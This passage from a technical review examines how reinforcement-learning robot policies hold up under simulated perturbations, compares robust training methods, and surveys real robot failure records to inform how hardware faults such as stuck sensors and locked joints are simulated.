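The main experiments of Glossop and colleagues used a cart-pole, the moving cart that balances a pole. PPO and SAC, two of the four algorithms, are ordinary ones. The other two, RARL and RAP, train the policy against an adversary, a second network that learns to upset the robot. RAP uses a whole population of adversaries instead of one. The disturbance entered at one of three points and followed one of five waveforms:

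| Waveform | Force on the pole | Error in the action | Error in the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise: a new random value at every step | Steady loss | Small loss | Small loss |
| Step: a sudden, lasting offset | Large loss | Large loss, though PPO held out up to about 5 N | Large loss |
| Impulse: an offset that lasts two steps | Abrupt failure | Abrupt failure | Almost no effect |
| Sawtooth: a repeated ramp with a sudden drop | Large loss | Little loss for PPO, more for the others | Score soon close to zero |
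| Triangle: a repeated ramp up and down | Large loss | Much like the sawtooth | Score close to zero even sooner |

White noise was the mildest waveform overall, probably because its errors partly cancel out, while a step's errors don't. Each sawtooth error also stayed on one side of zero, so it acted partly like a constant offset. An impulse in the observations gave the policy only two wrong readings, too few to matter, but an impulse of real force could knock the pole over. Testing with white noise alone would therefore have made all four algorithms look more robust than they were.

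The scores behind the table are flawed because they are per-step averages over only the steps each episode lasted. A policy that keeps the pole up for all 250 steps but sways, earning 0.6 per step, would score lower than one that earns 0.9 per step for 20 steps and then drops the pole. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022), which covers the same experiments, reports that SAC sometimes scored well under strong step disturbances because it failed quickly.

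Glossop and colleagues concluded that policies tolerate errors in actions better than errors in observations or outside forces. But in 2026, Xu and colleagues tested PPO on simulated piano-playing hands and found that errors in the actions and shifts in the hands' starting position did the most damage, while changes in gravity and friction mattered less. The tasks may explain the difference, since a policy can correct a cart that moves a little too far at the next step but can't undo a wrong key press. Neither experiment puts errors in newtons and errors in radians on a common scale, so a finding that action errors matter most partly reflects the tester's choice of large action errors.

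Chen and colleagues tested π0.5, a vision-language-action policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. They fine-tuned it to use two robot arms to insert a battery into a computer mouse, then applied eight perturbations at increasing severity. At the largest levels, the policy kept 0.95 of its normal performance under altered gravity but only 0.33 under image blur. The size of the image change was a poor predictor of the performance loss. Brightening changed the images about seven times as much as blurring but barely reduced performance. Blur probably removes the edges that the policy needs to find a small battery.

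Chen and colleagues' figures measure how closely the arms' joints followed a recorded demonstration, not how often the battery went in. An arm can follow the demonstration almost perfectly and still miss the slot by a few millimetres, so a figure of 0.95 doesn't mean that the task succeeded 95% as often as before.

How often a perturbation occurs matters as well as its size. Gu and colleagues found that noise in the observations of the four-legged Ant reduced performance more when it was added every 50 steps than every 100. PPO's score also fell more when a large language model chose the false observations than when uniform random noise between 0.2 and 0.8 was used. But the language model's changes had no enforced range, so some may have been larger than the random noise, which weakens the evidence that they were better chosen.

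### Do robust training methods help?

On the cart-pole, the adversarial methods hardly improved on PPO. PPO did best under step perturbations in the actions and observations, and it matched or beat the adversarial methods in most other tests. The paper names RAP as the best method under white noise in the actions, while Glossop's article names RARL, but the differences were small. RARL, which trains against outside forces, did somewhat better than the others under some of them.

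The 2026 results are slightly more favorable to robust methods. Chen and colleagues put all tasks on a common scale, where 0 is usually the score of a random policy and 100 is that of a strong reference, such as an expert policy. The 14 robust methods led the six ordinary ones by an average of 10.3 points at the mildest level of perturbation and 5.1 points at the most severe.

Both groups' scores fell as the severity rose, and a lead in points tends to shrink when both scores approach zero, so the relative advantage may have shrunk less. The training ranges may also have contributed. One of the robust methods uses domain randomization, or training in many simulations with randomly drawn physical parameters. For the walking robots, it drew gravity, body shape and motor strength from 0.9 to 1.1 times normal. The mildest tests used exactly 0.9 and 1.1, so they fell within the training range,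 but every higher level fell outside it.

A robust method is usually built by adding to an ordinary algorithm, so its lead over the ordinary methods also depends partly on that base algorithm. Chen and colleagues separate the effect of the addition from that of the base algorithm by comparing each method with its own base algorithm where they can. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| What the robust methods change | Gain over own base algorithm | Gain over all ordinary methods |
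|---|---|---|
| Online: the learning rule or the experience it uses | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
| Online: the simulated world | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Offline: the learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
| Offline: the recorded data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |
| Offline: adds futures predicted by a learned model | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |

The last row has the largest gain over the ordinary methods, but most of it comes from a good base algorithm, and the rest could be chance. Only the online methods clearly gain more than five points over their base algorithm. Some of that gain may come from longer training, since ATLA and ATLA-SA, which train against a network that falsifies the observations, had about 5 million training steps, compared with 2 million for PPO, their base algorithm. Chen and colleagues kept these budgets because the original ATLA experiments used them.

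On Hopper, a method's intended purpose did not reliably predict where it did well. Chen and colleagues tested this with 22 further perturbations, run once for the online methods and once for the offline ones. Among the online methods, domain randomization, which targets altered physics, came first under both altered physics and delays. ATLA-SA, which targets false observations, led on both false observations and altered actions. (Its score on false observations may not be comparable, because its network has a memory, which the gradient attack on observations can't handle.) Among the offline methods, the leader varied with the source of perturbation. An engineer who expects trouble with delays therefore has to test several methods, not just pick one described as handling delays.

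### Does it help to train with the perturbation?

Glossop and colleagues trained PPO and RAP for a million steps at various levels of white noise and tested each policy at every level. Policies trained without noise nearly always did best, even in noisy tests. Noise in the observations during training was especially harmful and cut the score to almost zero. Training with random forces on the pole helped slightly when the test forces were also strong, but scores remained far below normal. Another million steps of training did not help PPO, so too little training probably doesn't explain the poor results.

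Varying the physics during training worked much better. In supplementary experiments, Glossop and colleagues trained PPO on cart-poles with random pole lengths, pole masses and cart masses, then tested it with all three at 1.5 times their normal values. The tracking error was 17.3 for ordinary PPO and 0.18 for PPO with the widest randomization. At least on this simple task, randomization also helped against random taps on the pole, which were not part of either policy's training, reducing the error from 20.6 to 1.5. On a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, it had no clear advantage.

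Adversarial training could make the policy worse in normal conditions. With a medium-strength adversary, RARL's error under taps was 8.1, compared with 20.1 for PPO. But without disturbances, its error was 3.0, compared with PPO's 0.2. A user who expects few taps might prefer PPO.

Training with noise seems to have helped in experiments by Gu and colleagues, although it did not help on the cart-pole. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or actions of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. PPO's performance fell quickly as the noise grew, and it fell most when the noise appeared only in the test. One possible reason for the different results is that a HalfCheetah episode continues after a stumble. A cart-pole episode ends early when the pole falls, so training in heavy noise may provide few examples of good balancing.

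In one test, PCRPO, an algorithm that balances reward against safety limits, scored higher on the walking robot Walker2d when trained with noise in its actions or safety signal than without it. Noise in its observations lowered its score, so adding noise during training does not always help. Results from 2022 to 2026 are more consistent for domain randomization, which was among the strongest methods against altered physics in both the cart-pole and the Hopper experiments.

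### Several perturbations at once

Chen and colleagues ran their compound tests on the two strongest robust algorithms, ATLA-SA and an offline method called RORL. On Hopper they combined six changes. Masses varied between 0.81 and 1.17 times normal, and motor strength between 0.84 and 1.14 times normal. Friction also varied, and the torque had some noise. A force of 119 N pushed the torso for 80 milliseconds every five seconds, and every command arrived one or two steps (8 or 16 milliseconds) late.

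The delay alone reduced the score by about two-thirds. A hopping robot balances by reacting to its own motion, so a late reaction can tip it over, not just slow it down. Unlike the policies for the MEVIUS quadruped, these had trained without delay, so the result does not show that the problem can't be solved.

The second compound test used Pusher, a simulated arm that pushes an object to a goal. Moving the goal 25 centimetres, either along each of two axes or diagonally (the description is ambiguous), lowered the score by about a quarter. In both tests, changes to the physics lowered scores more than any other single source, and all the changes together lowered them further. Both algorithms fell below half of their normal scores.

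The Hopper test deserves more weight than the Pusher test because its ranges are plausible for a real machine, apart perhaps from the strongest pushes. On Pusher, the mass of the arm's links varied between 0.03 and 32 times normal, and the damping of its joints reached 1,800 times normal. Chen and colleagues adapted these ranges from an earlier study of transfer to a real robot, but they are enormous relative to Pusher's normal values. Physics changes that large would be expected to do the most damage, as they did, and a policy that fails with an arm 32 times too heavy could still be good enough for a real one.

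### High scores with broken limits

A simulator can also record what a count of successes leaves out, such as how far a joint went past its permitted range. Chen and colleagues tested five versions of PPO on two more realistic machines, the Unitree G1 humanoid and a Franka arm that had to pull a drawer open by more than 30 centimetres. They trained each version three times and ran 128 episodes per condition. In the drawer task, each episode had a budget for violations of the joint limits.

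PPO with domain randomization and a safety method called SPiDR both opened the drawer in about 99.6% of episodes under altered physics. SPiDR stayed within the budget in 84% of episodes, while PPO with domain randomization never did. SPiDR had an advantage because its training penalized exceeding the budget, but the rate of opened drawers alone would not have shown any difference between the two policies. When actions were delayed, the two humanoid policies with the highest performance scores stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes.

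## Which parts of real robots fail, and how often?

Researchers have reported rates from one failure every few hours, for rescue and military robots in the early 2000s, to about one broken motor every 500 hours in a laboratory. Control systems, motors, mechanical parts and loose screws appear often in these records. The rates are hard to compare because each group used its own definition of failure. The records also rarely describe how the broken part behaved, which is what a tester most needs to know.

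### Motors in long training runs

Some of the clearest figures come from robots that learn by trial and error on the hardware itself, because they run for thousands of hours. *ROBEL* (Ahn, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) describes two cheap robots built for this purpose: D'Claw, a three-fingered hand with nine motors, and D'Kitty, a four-legged walker with twelve. The paper gives approximate totals for 12 months at two sites. The last two rows of the table are calculated from these totals by division.

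| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Training hours | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Motors bought | 150 | 40 |
| Motors broken | 19 | 10 |
| Broken motors per 1,000 hours | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Broken motors as a share of those bought | 13% | 25% |

The two rates are closer than one would expect from so few breakages. If breakages are independent, the 95% interval is 1.3 to 3.3 breakages per 1,000 hours at site A and 1.0 to 3.7 at site B. The share of motors that broke is a worse measure than the hourly rate, because a laboratory can lower it by buying more spares.

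A year has only 8,760 hours, so the 9,000 hours at site A must be the combined running time of several robots. If each robot's hours were counted separately, nine or twelve motors were running during each hour, and one motor broke per 4,300 to 5,800 motor-hours. This range can't be narrowed because the totals don't separate the hands from the walkers. The totals also include the robots' development period. Ahn and colleagues call the finished design much more reliable but give no separate count for it.

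Each "motor" in these totals is a unit containing an electric motor, a reduction gear and a controller. The totals don't distinguish a stripped gear from a dead circuit board, though the two could leave the joint in very different states. The main reason for maintenance was loose screws rather than broken motors, and Ahn and colleagues attribute the loosening to vibration from repeated collisions.

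Chin, Majidi and Gupta (2024), in *Modular Parallel Manipulator for Long-Term Soft Robotic Data Collection*, adapted one of these tasks, turning a knob, for three soft fingers with two motors each. Their machine ran for just over a week, with two hours of planned cooling breaks, before one finger failed at a hinge and pushed itself out of its housing. One failure in about 174 hours of operation is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and is compatible with an average of anywhere from 47 to nearly 6,900 hours between failures. None of the six motors is reported broken, which is consistent with the rate in *ROBEL*, where the expected number over that week is about 0.2.

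*The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019) lists claims by industrial robot makers of 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, which is 80 to 200 times the interval between broken motors in *ROBEL*. Part of the gap is probably real, since a factory arm repeats planned movements while a learning robot keeps colliding with things. But the longer times are manufacturers' claims rather than failure counts from the people who run the machines.

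### Robots that fall

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Berkeley Humanoid*, recorded 38 falls of a 16 kg two-legged robot. The robot is metal, unlike the 3D-printed Berkeley Humanoid Lite of Chi and colleagues. It fell 15 times on unpaved roads, 14 times on grass, six times on stone brick and three times on a running track. They report no hardware damage apart from two failures, which they trace to loose screws and glue. They had the robot walking again within 3 to 5 seconds of most falls.

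If both failures resulted from falls, about 5% of falls broke something, with a 95% interval from roughly 1% to 18%. That is good evidence that this robot survives most falls. Liao and colleagues don't give the hours of operation, so we can't calculate a failure rate per hour. Without those hours, the 15 falls on unpaved roads also don't show that these roads are five times as dangerous as a running track, since the robot may have spent more time on them. The falls happened while the team was testing and debugging the hardware, and the record doesn't show how many began with a hardware fault, a poor policy or a loose stone.

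Nao, a humanoid weighing about 4.5 kg, fared much worse in robot soccer. At the 2010 RoboCup in Singapore, the organisers of the all-Nao league surveyed nearly 120 robots and found only 18 working properly, according to the blog of one of the teams, HTWK Robots (2010). Some teams with eight or more robots had one or none ready to play. Of the four that HTWK Robots had brought, one could play, two had trouble with their cameras, hips and ankles, and the last couldn't stand up.

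The 85% figure is the share of robots that were defective at one moment, not the rate at which they fail. It can be high even if new faults are fairly rare, because faults accumulate when teams train hard for months and repairs have to wait for the manufacturer. The survey was made public second-hand, and "working as they should" is a strict standard that a robot with one bad ankle joint would miss. Even so, the Naos show how much faults depend on how a robot is used. These were commercial machines, and competitive soccer with frequent falls had disabled or damaged most of them.

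### Robots in the field

The longest series of failure counts for ground robots began with *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003), which followed 13 robots of seven models for two years and found an average of 8 hours between failures. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) extended the data to 15 robots and three years. The average rose to 24 hours, and the robots were available for use 54% of the time. Availability is usually calculated as the time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the downtime, so these figures imply that each failure put a robot out of service for about 20 hours on average.

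Carlson and colleagues warn against using these averages as forecasts, because the time between failures and the time to repair varied widely. The ranking of causes also changed. In 2003, the robot's mechanical platform caused 42% of the failures of field robots and the control system 29%. A year later, with more data, the control system caused the most failures, at 32%, followed by the platform. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) then combined ten studies, including one of the rescue work at the World Trade Center.

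A much newer record covers Sentry, an autonomous underwater vehicle that surveys the deep sea. Its operators report on every dive. *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* (Thierauf and Scheutz, 2026) analysed 445 of these reports, covering about 5,400 hours and 12,000 kilometres. Nothing went wrong on 253 dives. Another 168 departed from the plan but reached their main goals, and the operators or the vehicle aborted the remaining 24.

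Sentry had a dive with some failure event every 28 hours but an aborted dive only every 225 hours, so the result changes by a factor of eight depending on the definition of failure. In the master's thesis *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, Carlson (2004) found a smaller effect, with the average time between failures ranging from 6 to 20 hours depending on the criteria.

Many of Sentry's events weren't hardware faults, because Thierauf and Scheutz count every departure from the plan as an event, including bad weather and planners' mistakes. On dive 510, for instance, a methane sensor on the recovery hook produced lopsided drag, and the vehicle drifted off its track lines at speeds above 0.6 m/s. The drag was closer to a disturbance than to a fault, since no part was broken, and a simulated sideways force might imitate it quite well.

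### Faults by part

Sorting the reports by part shows how few of them contain numbers.

| Part | Faults that arose in use | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Nao cameras; navigation sensors on Sentry that stopped giving usable data | None by part |
| Motors and gearboxes | Motor units in *ROBEL*; actuators on Sentry | 29 units in 14,000 hours in *ROBEL* |
| Power | Power failure, which Thierauf and Scheutz list as a type of hardware failure | None |
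| Wiring and communication | Short wireless range and low bandwidth on rescue robots in cities | None |
| Computer and control system | Unstable control systems on ground robots; crashed programs on Sentry | 32% of failures in the 2004 study |
| Structure | Loose screws and glue; a torn hinge; pieces of a Nao's head | 2 failures on Berkeley Humanoid, 1 soft finger |

The Naos' hip and ankle failures don't clearly belong in any row, because HTWK Robots don't say whether a motor, a gear or the frame was at fault. The 32% share in the row for computers is for "control system" failures, which may include software as well as electronics.

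Power and wiring faults may be more common than the empty cells suggest. A loose connector can look like a dead sensor, and whoever writes the log may record it as one. Berkeley Humanoid's builders also routed power and signal lines through hollow joint shafts to protect them from tearing. A robot without that protection might well have more cable faults, so the absence of such faults on this one is weak evidence about others.

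Thierauf and Scheutz report that mechanical and electrical failures were the most common type on Sentry, but that no single cause (hardware, software, environment or human error) accounted for more than half of the cases. They don't publish the count for each cause. Two language models first classified the cases from the written reports. Their classifications matched for only 68% of the cases that needed several steps of classification, and Thierauf and Scheutz resolved the rest by hand.

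### Sudden, intermittent and gradual faults

Intermittent faults were the most common on Sentry. Programs crashed and restarted by themselves, and navigation data disappeared when a sensor was out of range. Constant faults, such as dead actuators and the total loss of a sensor, made up more than a fifth of the cases and were generally the ones that ended a dive.

The soft finger came out of its housing suddenly, and most of the broken motors in *ROBEL* may also have failed suddenly, although nobody recorded how they broke. Wear is gradual, like the growing play in the gearbox that Chi and colleagues tested. Chin and colleagues show a foam manipulator that pushed an object with a fixed sequence of movements until sunlight had aged the foam so much that the task failed. They also point out that repairs and replacement parts change a machine abruptly. For example, a policy that has adapted to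 a worn finger has to control a different robot after the finger is replaced.

A fault can start out gradual, become intermittent, and end suddenly. For example, a screw may loosen over weeks, let a bracket rattle now and then, and finally drop out. In a log that lists only the last event, this fault would look sudden. The weeks before it may matter more for a policy than the final failure, because the robot was still working and the policy had to control it.

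### Why the record is thin

Engineers in other fields have standard methods for measuring and predicting reliability. According to *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability*, a technical report from Carnegie Mellon University, designers of mobile robots have made little use of them. Sentry is an exception because its operators follow a fixed reporting template whether or not anything goes wrong. Laboratories have less reason to keep such a log because they usually produce papers about policies or designs.

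Easy repairs also tend to go unrecorded. Two-thirds of the failures in two of the studies Carlson reviewed could be fixed in the field. The owners of a D'Claw can swap a broken motor, and Chin and colleagues needed only a new finger and some bolts. A student who tightens a screw between two trials is unlikely to report it, so the published success rate applies to a robot that was maintained between trials.

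Laboratory robots also operate in sheltered conditions. The longest walk that Liao and colleagues describe took 10 minutes and covered 364 metres, with people following the robot. Such a robot meets little rain or dust, and its operators can stop when something sounds wrong. Publication biases the figures towards reliable robots. Ahn and colleagues and Liao and colleagues give their figures in papers that present their own robots as reliable, and a group whose prototype broke often would have little reason to publish its failure count.

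### Choosing faults to simulate

At these rates, most ordinary trials on a real robot involve a healthy robot. If two motors break per 1,000 hours, a team that tests a policy for 10 hours has about a 2% chance of seeing one break, and would need around 500 hours to expect a single case. A team that wants to know how its policy performs with a dead motor therefore has to simulate the fault or cause it on purpose.

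For a legged robot or a robot hand, the loss of one motor is a sensible fault to start with, because *ROBEL* documents it at two sites. The totals don't show which motors broke or whether the joints went limp, locked or weakened, so the tester should try every joint in turn and simulate all three failures. The Sentry reports are a reason to add sensor signals that vanish and return, and the loose screws are a reason to add mechanical play that grows during an episode. These choices are based on evidence from a few machines, so the makers of a drone or a surgical arm would do better to start from their own repair records.

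Frequency alone is a poor guide to priority. If a simulation shows how often a robot falls once a fault is present, the tester can combine this with the rate of the fault:

falls per hour due to faults = sum over all faults of (rate of the fault × chance that it causes a fall)

Suppose a motor breaks twice in 1,000 hours and half of those failures make the robot fall, while a connector loses contact 20 times in 1,000 hours and a tenth of those faults make it fall. (These figures are invented, except for the motor's failure rate.) The motor then causes one fall per 1,000 hours and the connector causes two. A laboratory that logs only replaced parts would have no record of the connector faults.

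## Which hardware faults can be imitated by a perturbation?

A perturbation can imitate a hardware fault if someone knows the fault signature well enough to write it as a rule, and if the code can compute that rule from quantities in the wrapper or the physics model. Many faults in sensors, motors and data links meet both conditions. So do some broken joints and limbs, if the tester changes the physics model and not just the signals.

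In the example of the cable that loses contact only when the knee bends, an engineer may have found that contact breaks beyond 60 degrees. A wrapper can then read the knee angle from the simulator and blank the signal whenever the angle is larger. If nobody knows when contact breaks, the tester can only guess. If a fault depends on something the simulator doesn't model, such as motor temperature, the wrapper can't compute the fault from the simulator's state.

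### Faults and their operators

| Fault | Perturbation | What the tester has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor with an offset | Add a constant to the reading | The size and sign of the offset |
| Dead sensor channel | Replace the reading with zero | The value that the computer really receives |
| Stuck sensor | Keep repeating one old reading | When the sensor freezes, and for how long |
| Weak motor | Multiply the torque by a factor | Whether every torque shrinks or only the maximum |
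| Slow data link | Delay the signal with a buffer | The length of the delay, and whether it varies |

The perturbations are easy to program, but the information in the last column can be hard to get. For example, a dead channel doesn't always produce a zero. Depending on the electronics, the computer may receive a zero, the last good value, the largest number the channel can carry, or an error code. A zero from a gyroscope means the robot isn't rotating, while a zero from a knee encoder might mean the leg is straight. An engineer can often find out what a dead channel produces by unplugging the sensor on a healthy robot and logging what the computer receives.

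### An example with one variable

The effects of these faults are easiest to compare on an invented machine with a single quantity x, such as the tilt of a balancing robot, which should stay at zero. At each step, the tilt changes as follows:

x(t+1) = 1.05x(t) + u(t)

Without a command u, the tilt x grows by 5% per step. The controller receives a reading y and commands u = −0.3y. With a healthy sensor, y equals x, so the next tilt is 1.05x − 0.3x = 0.75x. An initial tilt of 1 shrinks to 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42.

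| Change | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise with standard deviation s | y = x + noise | x varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.45s |
| Constant offset b | y = x + b | x settles at −1.2b |
| Dead sensor | y = 0 | x grows by 5% per step |
| Motor at 80% strength | u = −0.24y | x shrinks by 19% per step |
| Reading four steps late | y(t) = x(t−4) | x swings back and forth, and the swings slowly die out |
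| Reading five steps late | y(t) = x(t−5) | The swings grow |
| Sensor stuck at its first reading, 1 | y = 1 | x(t) = 6 − 5(1.05)^t, which diverges |

With noise of standard deviation s, the long-run variance V of the tilt satisfies V = 0.75²V + 0.3²s², which gives V ≈ 0.206s² and a standard deviation of about 0.45s. With a constant offset b, the tilt x stops changing when x = 0.75x − 0.3b, which gives x = −1.2b. An offset therefore shifts the tilt by more than twice the typical error from noise of the same size.

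At a motor strength of k, the tilt is multiplied by 1.05 − 0.3k at each step. This multiplier reaches 1 when k is one-sixth, so the motor can lose more than 80% of its strength before the tilt stops shrinking. The controller has a smaller margin for delay. With a delay of four steps, the swings take about 50 steps to halve, but with five they grow by about 2% per step. A tester who tried only delays of up to four steps would see the robot steady itself slowly, with no sign of how close the limit was.

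The stuck sensor is deceptive in a different way. Its first few steps look better than those of the healthy robot:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy sensor | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Stuck sensor | 1 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.08 | −7.3 | −51 |

The controller keeps correcting a tilt of 1 that no longer exists. The correction is in the right direction at first, but it carries the robot past upright until it tilts the other way.

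### Why a noise test misses the stuck sensor

With a noisy sensor, the command still contains −0.3x, so the controller pushes back harder as the tilt grows. With a stuck sensor, the command is −0.3 whatever the robot does, and nothing opposes the 5% growth. Noise changes the spread of the tilt but never the multiplier of 0.75, so a successful noise test provides no information about what happens when the feedback disappears. (A real motor has a torque limit, so extreme noise could overwhelm it, but mild noise would not.)

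Suppose a second invented machine has a tilt that shrinks by 5% per step when left alone, and its controller commands u = −0.2y. Its multiplier is also 0.75, and noise gives it a spread of 0.30s, so it would score much like the first machine in a noise test. If its sensor sticks at 1, however, the tilt settles at −4 instead of growing without limit. Whether a robot survives a stuck sensor depends largely on how it behaves without feedback, which the noise test does not measure.

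A wrapper can imitate the stuck sensor perfectly, since it only has to store one number. But the tester must also choose when the sensor freezes. In the example, the robot tilts past 1 on the opposite side after 7 steps if the sensor freezes at a reading of 1, but after 63 steps if it freezes at 0.01, when the robot is almost upright. The second case would pass a test that ended after 50 steps.

### Stuck, dropped and delayed signals in the Real-World RL suite

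The Real-World RL suite, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released in 2020, covers eight tasks with four simulated bodies: a cart-pole, a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid. A wrapper starts faults at random in individual numbers of the observation. A stuck value repeats its last reading for a set number of steps, and a dropped value becomes zero. The user can apply the same two faults to the actions.

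The suite can also delay observations, actions or rewards by a fixed number of steps. Another setting repeats each action for several steps, as if the computer were too slow to produce a new command at every step. Physical quantities such as joint damping can drift from one episode to the next and then jump back, which is meant to imitate equipment that degrades until somebody replaces it.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues used one task per body and two learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. They trained for 30,000 episodes with each of five random seeds. They varied the probability of a sensor fault from 0 to 0.7 and its duration from 0 to 50 steps. They also delayed observations and actions by up to 20 steps and rewards by up to 100. The score was the average return over the last 100 training episodes.

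Both kinds of sensor fault lowered the scores considerably. Longer delays did too, and delaying observations had about the same effect as delaying actions. Delayed rewards did much less harm, except on the humanoid. The quadruped tolerated repeated actions best, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues attribute to its natural stability.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found that mild stuck-sensor faults did less damage than mild dropped-sensor faults, "even though the underlying information is the same". The one-variable example suggests this is because an old reading stays roughly right for a few steps, whereas zero may be wrong from the start. If the fault begins at a tilt of 1 and lasts up to eight steps, the stuck sensor leaves the robot closer to upright than the dropped one. From nine steps on, the stuck sensor is worse, because it makes the controller push in the wrong direction, while the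 dropped sensor only makes it stop pushing. The ranking of two faults can therefore reverse with their duration, so a result for short faults shouldn't be extended to permanent ones.

The algorithms trained with the faults already present, so these scores measure how well they can learn to control a robot with unreliable sensors. They don't measure how a policy trained without faults reacts when a sensor freezes for the first time. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues did test how D4PG policies trained without perturbations react to altered physics. When they changed quantities such as limb length, damping and friction, the policy failed completely in many cases.

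The suite's best-known benchmark combines nearly all the perturbations at three levels. The table shows the average returns of D4PG, which had the higher return in most of these tests. The maximum return is about 1,000.

| Task | No perturbations | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: swing the pole up | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker: walk | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
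| Quadruped: walk | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid: walk | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found the losses from combining the easy-level perturbations surprising, because each one alone left the algorithms close to their best performance. The losses may have arisen partly because some of the perturbations add up. The easy level delays observations by three steps and actions by three more, so each action responds to a situation six steps old, the same lag as under the medium action delay alone. Joint damping may also have handicapped the humanoid, since it was six to eight times the default at the easy level, according to the published settings.

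The benchmark is weak evidence about broken sensors in particular. At the easy level, each value has a 1% chance of sticking for one step, so the policy gets a reading that is one step late. That resembles a lost data packet more than a frozen encoder. At the hard level, the chance is 10% and the fault lasts ten steps. If the wrapper draws new faults only for working values, about half of all readings are stuck at any moment, which is far worse than most real robots would experience.

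The same probability also affects a robot with more sensors more often. With a 1% chance per value, at least one of the humanoid's 67 readings sticks in about half of all steps, compared with about 5% of steps for the cart-pole's five readings. The published settings let a user set a probability and a duration but not choose a sensor, so a user who wants to freeze only the left knee encoder halfway through an episode would have to write that perturbation separately.

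### Limp and locked joints

Some joint faults cannot be imitated just by changing a signal. *Saving the Limping* (2022), on quadrupeds that walk with a damaged leg, names locked and free-swinging joints as the most common faults. A leg with a free-swinging knee folds under the robot's weight, while a leg with a locked knee can still carry weight but may drag on the ground as it swings forward.

Zero torque makes a joint limp, not locked. The torque that holds a seized joint in place changes with the load at every moment, so no fixed command can reproduce it. The outcome of a simple change also depends on whether the policy's actions are torques or target angles:

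| What the code does | What the joint does |
|---|---|
| Sets the torque to zero | Swings freely |
| Repeats the last torque | Keeps pushing in one direction |
| Sets a position action to zero | Usually moves to its default angle and holds it with full strength |
| Freezes the target angle | Holds its position like a spring |
| Constrains the joint in the physics model | Stays locked |

Freezing the target angle is the signal change that comes closest to imitating a locked joint, but the joint still moves under load. If the position controller has a stiffness of 40 N·m/rad, a load of 10 N·m turns the joint by 10/40 = 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees, whereas a seized gearbox would hardly move. Making the controller ten times stiffer reduces the error to 0.025 radians, but a load above the motor's maximum torque would still push the joint away. To simulate a seized gearbox, the tester needs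 a constraint in the physics model.

The code for *Saving the Limping* applies such a constraint in NVIDIA's simulator Isaac Gym by overwriting the joint's limits, so that the joint can move only within a narrow range around one position. The code also randomizes the fault during training, because the effect of a lock depends on the robot's posture and surroundings when it happens. For example, a knee that locks while straight leaves the leg stiff and extended, while one that locks while bent may keep the foot from reaching the ground.

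Setting a joint's torque to zero imitates a limp joint poorly if the simulator leaves out joint friction, because the leg would swing too freely. On a real robot, an unpowered motor still has friction in its gearbox, and a highly geared joint may barely move by itself. *Multi-Task Learning of Active Fault-Tolerant Controller for Leg Failures in Quadruped robots* (2024) treats locked and powerless joints as separate tasks for the policy to learn. It also points out that few studies had looked at power loss, and that control becomes much harder if the hip and knee may fail together.

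### Damaged legs on a simulated ant

Some faults change the shape of the robot, which only the physics model can represent. Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms*, simulated four of them on Ant. All four affect the right rear leg, one of the two legs that do most of the pushing:

- The hip can move only 5 degrees to either side, instead of 30.
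- The ankle can move only between 65 and 70 degrees, instead of between 30 and 70.
- The lower leg has lost its outer half.
- The lower leg has broken in the middle, but the outer half still hangs from a free ball joint.

Schoepp and colleagues first trained policies on the healthy ant with PPO and SAC. They then introduced the fault, measured the return immediately, and let the policy continue learning with the damaged leg. The table gives averages over 30 runs, with PPO first and SAC second. In all cases the policy kept its trained network. Where the result depended on how old training data was handled, the table shows the better one.

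| Fault | At once | After 300,000 steps | After full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff hip | 3,075 / 2,831 | 4,464 / 4,343 | 5,397 / 5,679 |
| Nearly locked ankle | 1,200 / 395 | 2,139 / 2,569 | 5,578 / 5,106 |
| Outer half missing | 811 / 44 | 2,374 / 2,312 | 5,920 / 5,514 |
| Outer half hanging | 6,167 / 5,643 | 5,464 / 5,842 | 5,964 / 6,391 |

The two broken-leg faults show that "broken leg" is too vague a description to test. With half of the lower leg missing, PPO's return was 811. With the broken half still hanging from the joint, it was 6,167, about as high as after full retraining. Schoepp and colleagues explain that the motors could still push against the ground through the hanging piece. The ball joint is also an idealization, because it holds the two halves exactly end to end. A real leg dangling from its cables could bend, stretch or get caught under the robot, and the robot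 might perform much worse.

The high scores after retraining show that the damaged body can still move fast, but not that a robot could recover in time to be useful. In simulated time, 300,000 steps are about four hours of walking on the damaged leg, and full retraining takes 1.7 days for SAC and 17.4 days for PPO. A real robot would probably suffer more damage in that time.

Neither of the ant's stiff joints is completely locked. *Reinforcement Learning Algorithmic Adaptation to Machine Hardware Faults* (Schoepp, 2021), the earlier master's thesis behind this work, tested completely locked joints on a simulated Nao humanoid that had to touch a point in space with its fingertip. One fault reduced the range of a shoulder joint to exactly zero, and another held the finger joints at zero radians regardless of the commands.

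### A frozen sensor and a slipping elbow

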